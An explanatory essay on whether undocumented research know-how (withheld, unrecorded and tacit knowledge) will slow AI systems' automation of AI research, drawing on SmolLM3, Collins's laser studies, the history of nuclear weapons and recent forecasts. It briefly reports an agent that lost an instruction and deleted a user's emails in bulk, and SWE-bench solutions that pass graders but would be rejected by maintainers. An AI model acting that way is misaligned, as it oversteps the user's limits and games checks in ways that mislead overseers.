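# Undocumented research know-how as an obstacle to automated AI research

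## What research know-how is and why public text may lack it

Research know-how is the practical knowledge that people need to do AI research well but that public text does not contain. Much of it is held by frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies keep some of this knowledge secret. Nobody has written down other parts, including some that the people who know them could not write down if they tried. The early training of language models uses mostly public text, so the models may lack all of this knowledge.

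The gap matters because the same companies want AI systems to take over AI research. Some observers expect the missing know-how to slow or block that project. Others expect AI systems to learn the know-how soon from the laboratories' own records, from experiments the systems run themselves and from working alongside researchers.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how a team at the company trained a small language model called SmolLM3, including what a technical report would normally leave out. Such a report would normally include the model's size, which is 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It would also state that the team trained the model on 11 trillion tokens (word fragments) for nearly a month, using 384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the first stage of training used 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code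 and 3% mathematics. The team complains that published reports "only show what worked".

Someone working from the published literature would have started with the wrong share of code. Aryabumi and colleagues had recommended 25% in 2024, arguing that code also improves a model's reasoning about other things. When the team tried 25%, scores on English-language tests dropped significantly. At 10%, scores on those tests were no better than with no code at all, and the team kept the code only because it wanted a model that could write programs.

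During the training run, after the team replaced the program that feeds text to the chips, the loss (a running measure of the model's prediction error) looked noisier than before. This reminded the team of a bug from a few years earlier, in which the software had shuffled whole documents but not the pieces inside them. They checked and found the same flaw in the new program, so one long, low-quality file of code could fill an entire batch. A newcomer who didn't know about the earlier bug would have seen only a slightly noisier loss curve.

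A worse fault stayed hidden for a trillion tokens of training. The loss was falling and test scores were rising, but more slowly than the team expected, and the model was doing worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point. The team noticed because it still had intermediate copies of the predecessor for comparison. The code that split the model across two chips had caused the problem by giving both halves the same random seed. Small trial runs of 100 billion tokens had used the same split, and their results had made sense. The team abandoned the run and started again.

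Researchers need similar judgment when the loss suddenly jumps. A jump may be temporary or the start of a collapse, and Hugging Face admits that it does not fully understand why large training runs become unstable.

Tunstall goes further in the abstract for his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, claiming that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. He leads Hugging Face's post-training team, so this is hardly independent confirmation. SmolLM3 is also far smaller than a frontier model, and outsiders can mostly only guess what OpenAI or Anthropic had to learn to train theirs.

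### Withheld, unrecorded and tacit knowledge

The story of SmolLM3 is now public, and any model trained since October 2025 may have it in its training data. Much of the know-how it supplied had been missing from public text only because nobody had written it up. Knowledge can be missing for other reasons, though, and the remedy depends on the reason.

*Withheld knowledge* is knowledge that a laboratory has written down but not published, such as the exact data mixture of a commercial model. A learner needs only access to it. A laboratory can give its own models that access, so withheld knowledge is a serious obstacle for outsiders but a fairly weak one for a laboratory that wants to automate its own research.

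*Unrecorded knowledge* could be written down but never was. This covers most failed experiments. Access to a laboratory's files does not help, so somebody has to collect the knowledge. A laboratory can start logging every run, but to learn why somebody dismissed an idea as hopeless in a conversation two years ago, it has to question the people involved before they forget or change jobs.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that its holder can use but cannot fully put into words, so better note-taking will not capture it. A learner needs either practice with feedback or data covering many cases of what an expert saw, what the expert did, and how it turned out. Hugging Face thinks that training models is largely a skill of this sort. It argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains a model every year, and it cites the Chinese teams behind Qwen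 and DeepSeek as examples. It offers no measurements, and those teams differ from slower ones in many other ways, such as funding.

Knowledge can move between these categories. While the SmolLM3 team was looking at the noisy loss, its suspicion was close to tacit. Once the team had looked at how the new program read its files, it could put that suspicion into a sentence that anybody can read. An argument about "tacit knowledge" in AI research may therefore be about facts that nobody has bothered to state, so it helps to check which of the two an author means.

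### Polanyi and Collins

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his opening example, the human face. People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. A witness can put together a likeness from a police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only because the witness can already match each drawn feature against the whole face they remember. Polanyi concluded that when nobody can specify an art in detail, it passes from master to apprentice by example.

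In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. Collins came to the subject by studying how scientists learned to build a new laser, and he later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense, is tacit "for no deep reason". People keep it secret, or an expert does not realise that the learner needs it. They can state it, at least a bit at a time, when they have reason to. Machine learning has a lot of this knowledge, including secret data recipes and the fact that a 25% share of code hurt SmolLM3. Collins's category covers both withheld and unrecorded knowledge, but the two need to be separated here because a laboratory's own models can access what it withholds from the public but not what nobody recorded.

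Somatic tacit knowledge consists of bodily skills. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which Chicago Reference gives in its description of Collins's 2010 book on the subject. Collins holds that science could in principle make this knowledge explicit too. Machine learning has no example in this bodily sense, since nobody trains a model by balance or touch. The closest equivalent is a researcher's practised ability to spot trouble in a loss curve by looking at it.

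Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and individuals have it by taking part in the community's life. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but how much a loaf may vary depends on what people in that society accept. A similar example in machine learning would be a sense of what counts as a convincing result, or of which problems are worth a year's work. Collins says that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he adds that some genius may prove him wrong tomorrow.

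*What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies Collins's scheme to machine learning. The team built an agent, meaning an AI model that acts over many steps with tools, to rebuild the code behind published papers. They use relational knowledge to mean what the agent can work out from the code of the works that a paper cites, for instance that the authors reused someone else's module. Somatic knowledge is what the agent finds out by running the code, such as judging from a training log whether an implementation is correct, which is quite different from Collins's meaning. Collective knowledge is the conventions, such as standard ways of preparing data, that the agent infers from many related projects. The agent's programs came on average within about 10% of the official results.

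This is useful engineering, but it cannot show whether machines can acquire tacit knowledge, because Li and colleagues' definition assumes that they can. They call a decision tacit if the agent cannot settle it from the paper alone but can settle it with the related code, the output of its own runs and the wider community's implementations. The definition therefore excludes anything the agent still cannot settle with those sources.

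Language models give some reason to doubt Collins's view that machines cannot acquire collective knowledge, at least where conventions are concerned. They have learned many social conventions, such as those of grammar and politeness, that nobody listed for them. Machines seem able to learn a community's conventions when these leave enough traces in text and code, but the conventions inside a frontier laboratory leave very few public traces.

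### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

AI researchers encountered the problem of tacit knowledge long before language models. In the 1970s many of them built expert systems, programs that applied rules of the form "if the patient has these symptoms, consider this disease". Specialists called knowledge engineers got these rules from human experts, mostly by interviewing them. Feigenbaum's *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) listed acquiring experts' knowledge among the important problems in designing such systems, and the difficulty became widely known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts could make a diagnosis but could not reliably explain how they had made it. The rules they did manage to state took time to collect and tended to have exceptions they had forgotten.

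Machine learning made it possible to automate skills that experts still could not explain. Polanyi's own example was recognising faces. A network learns to do this from enough photographs labelled with names, without anyone stating a rule, and its builders cannot state one afterwards either.

Examples from experts are not always necessary. Polanyi had argued that a person needs some tacit foreknowledge of a solution even to see a good problem. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon replied that it is enough to have a procedure that produces candidate solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. Chuma and colleagues see this approach in the line of systems from AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, to AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems. In these systems, a trained network proposes moves or proof steps, an exact check (the rules of the game, or a program that verifies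 proofs) accepts or rejects the outcome, and training uses the result to update the network. The judgment that guides the search is stored in the network's weights, and nobody can read it there as rules. They conclude that Simon was right that a generator and a test would be enough, but wrong to expect that people could state the rules of thumb that steer the search.

A machine can acquire a skill that no human can explain, but it needs either data that show the skill or a cheap, reliable test of success. Photographs provide the data for face recognition, and the rules of Go provide a test. It is much less clear that frontier research has either. A published paper reports a project's outcome but leaves out most of the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them. The only sure way to test whether an idea improves a large model may be to train one, which can take weeks and cost a great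 deal of money. Laboratory records, such as code history, experiment logs and messages, come closer to showing the skill, though researchers did not write them to teach it.

### Where know-how enters AI research

"AI research" covers many kinds of work, some of which depend on know-how more than others. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, divides this work into over sixty tasks. Epoch modelled the list on O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations, but made its tasks narrower. O*NET's entries for a computer research scientist can be as vague as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch's staff rated each task on the list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement, though they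 call the ratings quite subjective. The tasks fall into six categories, which Envisioning's *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

Much of the know-how in AI research is called *research taste*, meaning judgment about which problems to choose, which experiments to run and what to conclude from the results. *Experimental taste* is the narrower skill of designing and interpreting experiments once the problem has been chosen.

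Choosing a problem is the part of research that depends most on taste, but papers almost never record the problems that researchers passed over. Hugging Face observes that many training projects fail because they set out to train a model that nobody needed, a mistake that good engineering cannot fix.

The parts of a training setup affect one another, and no team has enough computing time to test every combination, so researchers have to choose what to test. Hugging Face warns that testing a choice that makes no difference, even flawlessly, wastes as much computing time as sloppily testing one that does. Knowing which choices make no difference is a form of know-how, and much of it comes from old failures that nobody published.

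Implementation depends less on undocumented know-how, because public text contains an enormous amount of code and a crash shows that a program has a fault. The seed error in SmolLM3 was an exception. The code ran and the model learned, so the only sign of the error was slightly disappointing results.

Running an experiment includes monitoring it, which Epoch AI describes as catching problems as they emerge and returning the run to a healthy course. Some of this monitoring amounts to checking a number on a dashboard. The SmolLM3 team, for example, expected 13,500 to 14,000 tokens a second and treated any lasting departure from that range as a warning, but it had no such threshold for the noisy loss curve.

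Interpreting results requires knowing how measurements can go wrong. The SmolLM3 team dropped one test of long documents because it gave different scores to models that differed only in their random seed. The team also discovered by chatting with a half-finished model, not from its test scores, that a bug had deleted every system message (the standing instructions for how a model should behave) from the training data.

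Epoch's example of a task that needs "taste" is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training, though its list has no separate category for scaling up. Small experiments are cheap to run, but their results sometimes mislead. Learning which results to trust requires seeing many of them alongside the large-scale results that followed, and few people outside the frontier laboratories have had that chance.

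### The link to a software intelligence explosion

A *software intelligence explosion* is a speed-up in AI progress that occurs when AI systems improve AI software while computing hardware stays roughly fixed. Better AI systems do better research, which produces even better systems, so progress can accelerate without new chip factories. Epoch AI says many experts want to know when AI research will be fully automated because they expect that to set off an explosion of this general kind.

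Missing know-how can slow automated AI research in two ways. First, it can limit the speedup from automation. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the time in a research project goes to judgments that only experienced people can make, and that AI systems do everything else instantly. The project then runs only five times as fast, however capable the systems become at the other four-fifths. Second, if the number of chips does not grow, neither does the number of large experiments they can run with a given amount of compute each, so progress depends more on choosing the right experiments, which takes research taste.

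Neither point rules out an explosion. Fivefold is a lot, and Epoch notes that an explosion could start well before full automation, because AI systems would probably speed up research substantially before then. Epoch also allows that future systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. A list of what human researchers do and know would then be a poor guide to what those systems need.

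## The case that missing know-how will slow automated AI research

Several writers argue that AI systems will struggle with research because researchers learn so much of their trade outside books and papers. None of them makes the complete case for AI research in particular, but their claims fit together into one argument:

1. Good research depends on knowledge that the published record does not contain.
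2. People gain this knowledge by doing research and by working alongside others who do it.
3. Current AI models learn mostly during training, and little of what they encounter afterwards changes them for good.
4. Over time, research moves no faster than the steps that need this knowledge.
5. AI systems will therefore automate AI research more slowly than their skill at coding suggests.

In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti make the claims about papers and practice for science in general. They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg, with papers and books at the tip and laboratory notebooks and technical manuals just under the surface. What researchers know but nobody has recorded, including most of their failures, lies far below. A newcomer picks this up over lunch with a technician or a beer at a conference, and some of it is lost whenever a postdoc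 leaves. Georgescu and Narayanamurti treat mathematics as an exception because mathematicians document their work unusually well, which they think is one reason AI has done so well there.

The claim about pace is an application of Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when only part of a system gets faster. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, describes how the law might apply to AI laboratories. Suppose people must still do a share *h* of the original work and AI systems do the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then runs 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. If *h* is 20% and *s* is 10, the project runs about 3.6 times faster, which is below the fivefold ceiling already described. But if AI systems learn enough to reduce *h* to 5%, the ceiling rises to twentyfold.

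So the argument holds only if *h* stays large. This could happen through what Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. They think AI research might still progress very rapidly in this case, but people would remain central to it.

Missing know-how could also slow automation if every stage of research needs some human work. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026) argues that each stage of a social science project includes some work a researcher can delegate to an agent and some that needs a person. If AI research is similar, a laboratory could not hand over all of the work of running experiments and keep only the choice of problems for people. Zhang illustrates this conceptual framework with his own software but does not test it.

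In the strong form of the argument, AI systems cannot acquire the know-how at all, so some steps will always need people. In the moderate form, they can acquire it, but slowly enough to hold back the rest of the work. Hardly anyone in this debate defends the strong form for every possible machine. Georgescu and Narayanamurti think that AI could absorb tacit knowledge if it took part in every aspect of scientific life, including having coffee with colleagues, though they expect this to take time. They also accept that people could write down some of the missing knowledge, such as the reasons for a design choice, and that AI could help.

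One clear case of a machine learning socially held knowledge would weaken the strong form of the argument but not the moderate form, which is a claim about speed.

### The laser that nobody could build from papers

The classic evidence that written accounts are not enough comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which studied laboratories trying to copy a new design, the transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. It ran at a much higher gas pressure than earlier gas lasers. At such pressures, electricity tends to jump through the gas in an arc, but the laser needs it to spread evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory had one working in early 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970.

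In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were building one. He interviewed their members at length, and later interviewed people at the North American laboratories where the technique originated. The case suited his purpose because it was easy to tell whether a laboratory had built a working laser.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. In four of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped, someone moved to another laboratory for a long stay. Only people who had built a laser themselves could act as go-betweens. Twice he heard of people who had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the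 particulars" but had never built one.

Secrecy caused some of the trouble. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which kept information from visitors who did not know what to ask.

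The rest of the trouble arose because the experts did not know what mattered either. One laser worked only because of its transformer's inductance, which people at the time thought insignificant. A visitor from the Canadian laboratory recognised its importance from earlier experience. The laboratory that had built another version passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But a second British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that asking around would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

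*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how well sapphire holds a vibration. Western laboratories did not repeat them successfully until the summer of 1999, about twenty years later and after years of trying. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

This is good evidence for the moderate form but rather poor evidence for the strong one. Anyone who knew about the inductance or the banister rail could have explained it in a sentence. The laser builders eventually got the knowledge they lacked, and only some of it was tacit, while much of it had been withheld or unrecorded.

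Collins acknowledged limits to his case. He called the field unusually suitable for his thesis because it was new and experimental. He also accepted that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and noted that a British defence laboratory and a French one had been no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. A laboratory with enough skill may learn nearly as quickly by experimenting as by being taught.

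### Copying the atomic bomb

The stakes were higher with nuclear weapons, and governments spent almost without limit on them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded from the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the bomb would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A country that wanted one again would have to do something closer to inventing it than to copying it.

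*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi's summary for newspaper readers, gives the main cases. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave their work top priority. They set out only to copy the design, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to create it. Britain also tried to copy it, with help from several scientists who had worked on the original, but took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different bomb.

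Later designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to simulate explosions, but designers at the two main American weapons laboratories insisted to Mackenzie and Spinardi that they still needed human judgment. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was shrinking as people retired.

It is hard to know how much of the Soviet delay was due to missing know-how. The country was in ruins and had to produce plutonium, which Mackenzie and Spinardi call a massive effort. No one knows how long the project would have taken without Fuchs. Mackenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

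A secret American exercise in the 1960s supports the same conclusion. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked whether they could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They designed a bomb. A design on paper is not a working weapon, but the exercise suggests that intelligent outsiders can get a long way on public knowledge. Perhaps public text is enough for a basic version of many technologies, and know-how matters most for the refined ones. If so, missing know-how would make it harder to automate frontier research, where only the refined version counts.

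The nuclear argument also relies on a broad definition of tacit knowledge. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Spinardi and MacKenzie define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words "and perhaps cannot". This includes things that people could have written down but didn't. The history of the bomb therefore shows that the existing documents were not enough, but it doesn't show that better documents would have failed too.

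### How well the comparison fits AI research

An AI agent in a frontier laboratory is in a much better position than a British physicist in 1971. Secrecy is a small problem because the laboratory can give its agents access to its files. The work requires no machining of electrodes and little other manual skill.

Copying a training program is also far more reliable than copying a laser. One British group told Collins that they had built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but it did not work, and they gave up after failing to find out why. Two copies of a training program can be identical, and if they are not, a computer can list every difference in seconds. Runs can still diverge because of chips or random numbers, but a team has far more information for finding the cause than the British group had.

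Records also help when experts don't know which details matter. No one mentioned the inductance because no one thought it was important. A code history preserves every setting, so an agent can examine the ones no researcher would think to mention.

Still, a complete record does not show which details matter. SmolLM3's random seed error, for example, went unnoticed even though it was in the code from the start. Records also omit ideas that people dismissed without writing anything down.

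The comparison with lasers and bombs therefore overstates the difficulty for AI research, perhaps by a lot. It applies best to expert judgment about what a result means. People get that judgment from experience, and it is not obvious that agents can do the same.

### Lee's argument from frozen weights

In May 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that today's agents are not close to being scientists. He accepts that language models have implicit knowledge of their own. To check, he gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012, and it wrongly guessed two other writers as the author. Given four more paragraphs, it confidently named Lee but could not point to anything in the text that identified him.

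He argues that a model gains this kind of knowledge in training, which sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Once the company releases the model, the weights stay fixed. ChatGPT can recognise Lee's writing because he has published a great deal, but it is much worse at learning the style of an unfamiliar author. People, by contrast, keep learning as they work. While scientists run experiments, their brains look for patterns, and they come away with new hunches.

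One way an agent can carry information forward is through its context window, the text the model can take into account at once. For leading models the limit has been around a million tokens for a couple of years, but developers try to stay well below it because very long contexts are expensive and models handle them less well. When the window fills up, the software summarises or deletes older material, which can remove important instructions. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. A summary left out the second instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

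Agents can also write notes to files and read them later. The investor Marc Andreessen has praised this arrangement, saying "your agent is just its files", because its owner can swap the underlying model and keep everything else. Lee sees this reliance on files as the weakness. He compares it to employing a different temporary worker every week, each of them well trained, who spends hours on Friday documenting the week's work for the next. But the notes can pass on only what the writer can put into words, which leaves out the hunches.

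Lee concludes that agents have "no reliable or scalable way to build implicit knowledge" from what they encounter after training. He thinks fixing this will require at least an overhaul of the software around the models, and may mean rethinking the transformer, the network design that nearly all of them use. This is the moderate form of the argument, in which an automated AI researcher might arrive eventually, but not soon and perhaps not with the current design.

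The argument is good, but a key step is untested. In a reply under the article in his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee says he doubts anyone could teach a chatbot to recognise a new author, but he lacks the unpublished writing he would need to test this. His experiment shows that a model can have knowledge it cannot explain, but not how much a model can learn from, say, a hundred thousand words of an unfamiliar writer placed in its context window.

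Readers raised other objections there. One points out that companies can collect records of what their agents have done and train the next model on them, and wonders whether people do anything fundamentally different. Another responds that it depends on whether engineers can train a model on such records so that it draws the right lessons without forgetting other things. A third claims that updating a model's weights as it works is almost trivial technically, and that the real problem is how slowly language models learn. If so, the obstacle is poor sample efficiency, meaning models need too much experience to acquire a skill, and the frozen weights are a side issue.

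Lee's comparison also leaves out that temporary workers must each be trained separately, while thousands of agents can run on the same weights. A lesson included in the next training run therefore reaches all of the agents. A laboratory that retrains often enough could manage with agents that learn nothing between training runs, but whether it can retrain that often and whether the lessons survive the process are empirical questions.

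Toner and colleagues agree with Lee about this weakness in current AI systems. They write that the systems have no way to accumulate skills over time as people and animals do, and that high levels of automation probably require, among other abilities, learning new facts and skills on the fly.

### Whether machines can share a community's knowledge

The strong form holds only if there is some reason why better records, more training or a new design could never be enough. Collins and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have offered the best-known reasons.

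Dreyfus criticised AI programs including the expert systems of the 1980s. A reader at Understanding AI takes his point to be that people have to learn some abilities through practice and cannot put them into words. Dreyfus himself went further, and thought that human understanding depends on having a body and sharing a way of life with others. The same reader thinks language models escape part of the criticism because training gives them something like practice. On a user's own task, though, a model can do only as well as the instructions the user can write down allow, unless the next model's training includes that task. In this form, Dreyfus's objection is a version of Lee's.

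Collins argues that collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and that machines cannot act in ways that depend on interpreting a social situation because they do not live in that society. According to Taber's review of his 2010 book, Collins describes individuals as parasites that feed on this knowledge. Collins has held a view like this for most of his career. In a 2021 *Physics Today* Q&A, he said that science is "more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on pieces of information.

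In his early laser paper, Collins argued that even algebra depends on unstated rules. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, that it can stand for any number, that its value in one equation may or may not carry over to another, and that a capital *X* sometimes means something else. Collins wrote that trying to list all the rules would produce something like a list of every use of *x* ever made, which could not guide anybody's future use of the symbol. This example now counts against him, because language models have learned to use *x* from something close to that list and handle it correctly in problems that nobody has written before.

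Collins could answer that the models rely on a convention people made. Mathematicians settled how to use *x* long ago and left millions of examples. If they changed their habits tomorrow, people would adjust by talking to one another, while a model couldn't adjust until there was new text. This is a fair reply, but it concedes a lot, because it reduces the problem to staying in touch with a community, which a company can do something about.

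The philosopher Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in the sense defined by Martin Davies. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if one internal state is responsible for the whole pattern of behaviour that the rule describes, whether or not the system can state the rule. For example, a model would tacitly know a rule of grammar if the same internal mechanism were at work in every sentence where the rule applies, but not if it had only memorised unrelated phrases.

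Budding and Collins could both be right, because her claim is about what is inside one knower and his is about how the knower keeps up with everyone else. Neither claim settles whether a model can learn to judge which experiment is worth a month of computing time. But if Budding is right, the fact that this judgment is tacit is not enough to rule that out.

### Sceptics of an intelligence explosion

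In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. He thinks better sample efficiency will not help when the relevant data do not exist. He thinks simulations will not help either, because a system that has never done the real task cannot tell whether success in the simulation will carry over to it. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects AI systems sealed in a data centre to keep improving at tests but to perform disappointingly on work outside it.

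He quotes two others who hold similar views. Herbie Bradley warns against treating AI laboratories as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, writes of a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI would improve through wide use in the economy. AI companies are building skills into their models one by one, which suggests to Patel that they expect the models to keep generalising poorly.

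Reed argues against a slightly different claim. He is willing to suppose that AI systems will automate AI research, but he denies that they would then quickly become superhuman at everything else, such as curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large company. He makes an explicit exception for coding, because public code is a record of the work itself, whereas most text about other jobs only describes the work or gives advice about it.

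AI research falls on both sides of that line. An enormous amount of code is public, but papers seldom explain why researchers chose a particular experiment, so that choice is more like Reed's other examples. His argument therefore applies to models that learn only from public text, but much less to a company's own models, because the company generates the missing data every day. Toner and colleagues likewise note that frontier companies have a substantial advantage in collecting data on frontier AI research. They think these companies could conceivably automate their own research fully and still lack the data to do well in other fields.

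Reed's more worrying evidence about judgment comes from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. He reports that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic grader accepts. Those solutions pass the tests, so the maintainers must be objecting to something the tests miss. The same failure could easily happen in AI research, for instance when a change improves a score without improving the model.

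Reed also thinks that the current method of adding skills is slow. Companies train models in practice environments, and Mechanize, a company that sells them, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single observed failure. Reed asks whether anyone expects to reach superintelligence at that rate. But Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a frontier company told their workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made himself. This suggests that adding a skill need not always take a week, though one insider's anecdote is weak evidence, and nobody has shown that a thousand generated environments teach as much as a thousand handmade ones.

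The workshop's participants disagreed about whether missing skills would hold AI research back, and Toner and colleagues doubt that early evidence will settle the question. People who expect fast progress can treat each remaining weakness as the next thing to fix, while those who expect slow progress can answer that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones to specify and check. Toner and colleagues propose watching whether human researchers keep finding new tasks that AI cannot do as AI takes over parts of their work.

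## The case that AI systems will acquire the know-how soon

People who expect AI systems to get past this obstacle mostly accept that public text leaves out a great deal. They give four arguments that the gap will not matter for long, any one of which could be right even if the others were wrong. First, laboratories can collect the missing know-how from their own staff and projects. Second, most progress needs little of it. Third, models may gain research taste as they have gained other skills. Fourth, until they do, people can supply the judgment while AI does everything else.

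### Access to the work

A company that wants an AI system to learn a job usually has to get the data from outsiders. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. But a laboratory that wants to automate AI research already employs the experts and owns the workplace. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases its access argument on this difference.

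Suppose a laboratory's agents are bad at one part of research, such as deciding when to abandon a failing experiment. Staff can study the agents' mistakes and write demonstrations of good decisions for the next model to imitate, or have current models write them after thinking for a long time. They can write tests and scoring guides to measure whether the next model has improved. They can also build practice environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the task repeatedly and training rewards the successful attempts. If the agents still fail at the real work, staff can see that and try again.

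Forethought also argues that improving training data is fairly easy while some person already has the skill, because the company only has to extract it. To surpass the best people, AI would have to construct better examples than any that exist. Research know-how is the easier case, at least at first, because the company's own researchers have it.

However, Forethought makes the access argument about a later period, when AI systems have reached rough parity with human researchers. It defines parity as the point at which a company would make about as much research progress using only its AIs as using only its people. Forethought is much less confident about how soon laboratories will reach parity, and concedes that missing data "might significantly delay automating AI R&D", partly because little data demonstrates good research taste.

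The length of the delay depends on how well reinforcement learning generalises from practised tasks to others. If it generalises badly, a laboratory may need specialised data for most parts of the research process. It might have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments that cover the whole range of their tasks. Forethought expects data problems to slow the later explosion as well, partly because little will have been written about new techniques when they arrive. But it would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the explosion takes.

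The concession matters a lot because missing know-how would hold AI research back most in the period before parity. A laboratory has the same access to its own work then, but its models are worse at writing demonstrations and tests, so its people have to write more of them.

Those people are expensive and few. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for several frontier laboratories. He says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the supply of human expertise severely limits this work. For example, his company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. It needs experts in such attacks to design the tasks, and only a limited number are available to hire. McIntyre warns that going too fast produces "slop". A frontier laboratory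 already employs experts in AI research, but making demonstrations takes time away from their research.

Reed was willing to suppose in his essay that AI research would be automated, but he is more doubtful in the same Transformer article. He says the need for data would slow the automation of research, because too much of the knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He expects the first attempt to use any new kind of data to fail, and such delays to add up to years. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, expects that "the market economy will find a way". AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data. They can also pay for the missing studies, but they would still have to wait for the results.

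Meta has sought direct access to how its employees work. TechRadar's *Meta is logging employees’ keystrokes and screenshots to train AI agents* reports that in April 2026 the company began recording its American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, to teach agents ordinary computer use, such as navigating menus. Employees circulated petitions, and Meta gave them limited ways to opt out. In June Meta paused the programme after finding that everyone at the company could access the recordings, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach*. A Meta vice president said the company had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value.

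A laboratory might get more cooperation from a few hundred well-paid researchers who believe in the project. But even a perfect recording of a researcher's screen would leave out the experiments she decided against, unless she explained her reasoning to an agent as she worked. Where her knowledge is tacit, access to her work gives the laboratory only examples, and a model still has to learn the skill from them.

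### Progress by trial and error

The next two arguments come from *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject. Its Claude models are its main source of income, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and in November it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports. The idea that Claude will soon speed up its own development would obviously appeal to investors. Anthropic also writes that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, which seems to run against that commercial interest. Still, much of the paper's evidence is internal data that outsiders cannot check.

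Anthropic accepts that people still choose the problems, and that critics may think this choice matters most. It replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between researchers "scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again", which Anthropic thinks Claude excels at. It concludes that progress at scale depends mostly on tools and resources, because these determine how many experiments a laboratory can run at once and how quickly it gets the results.

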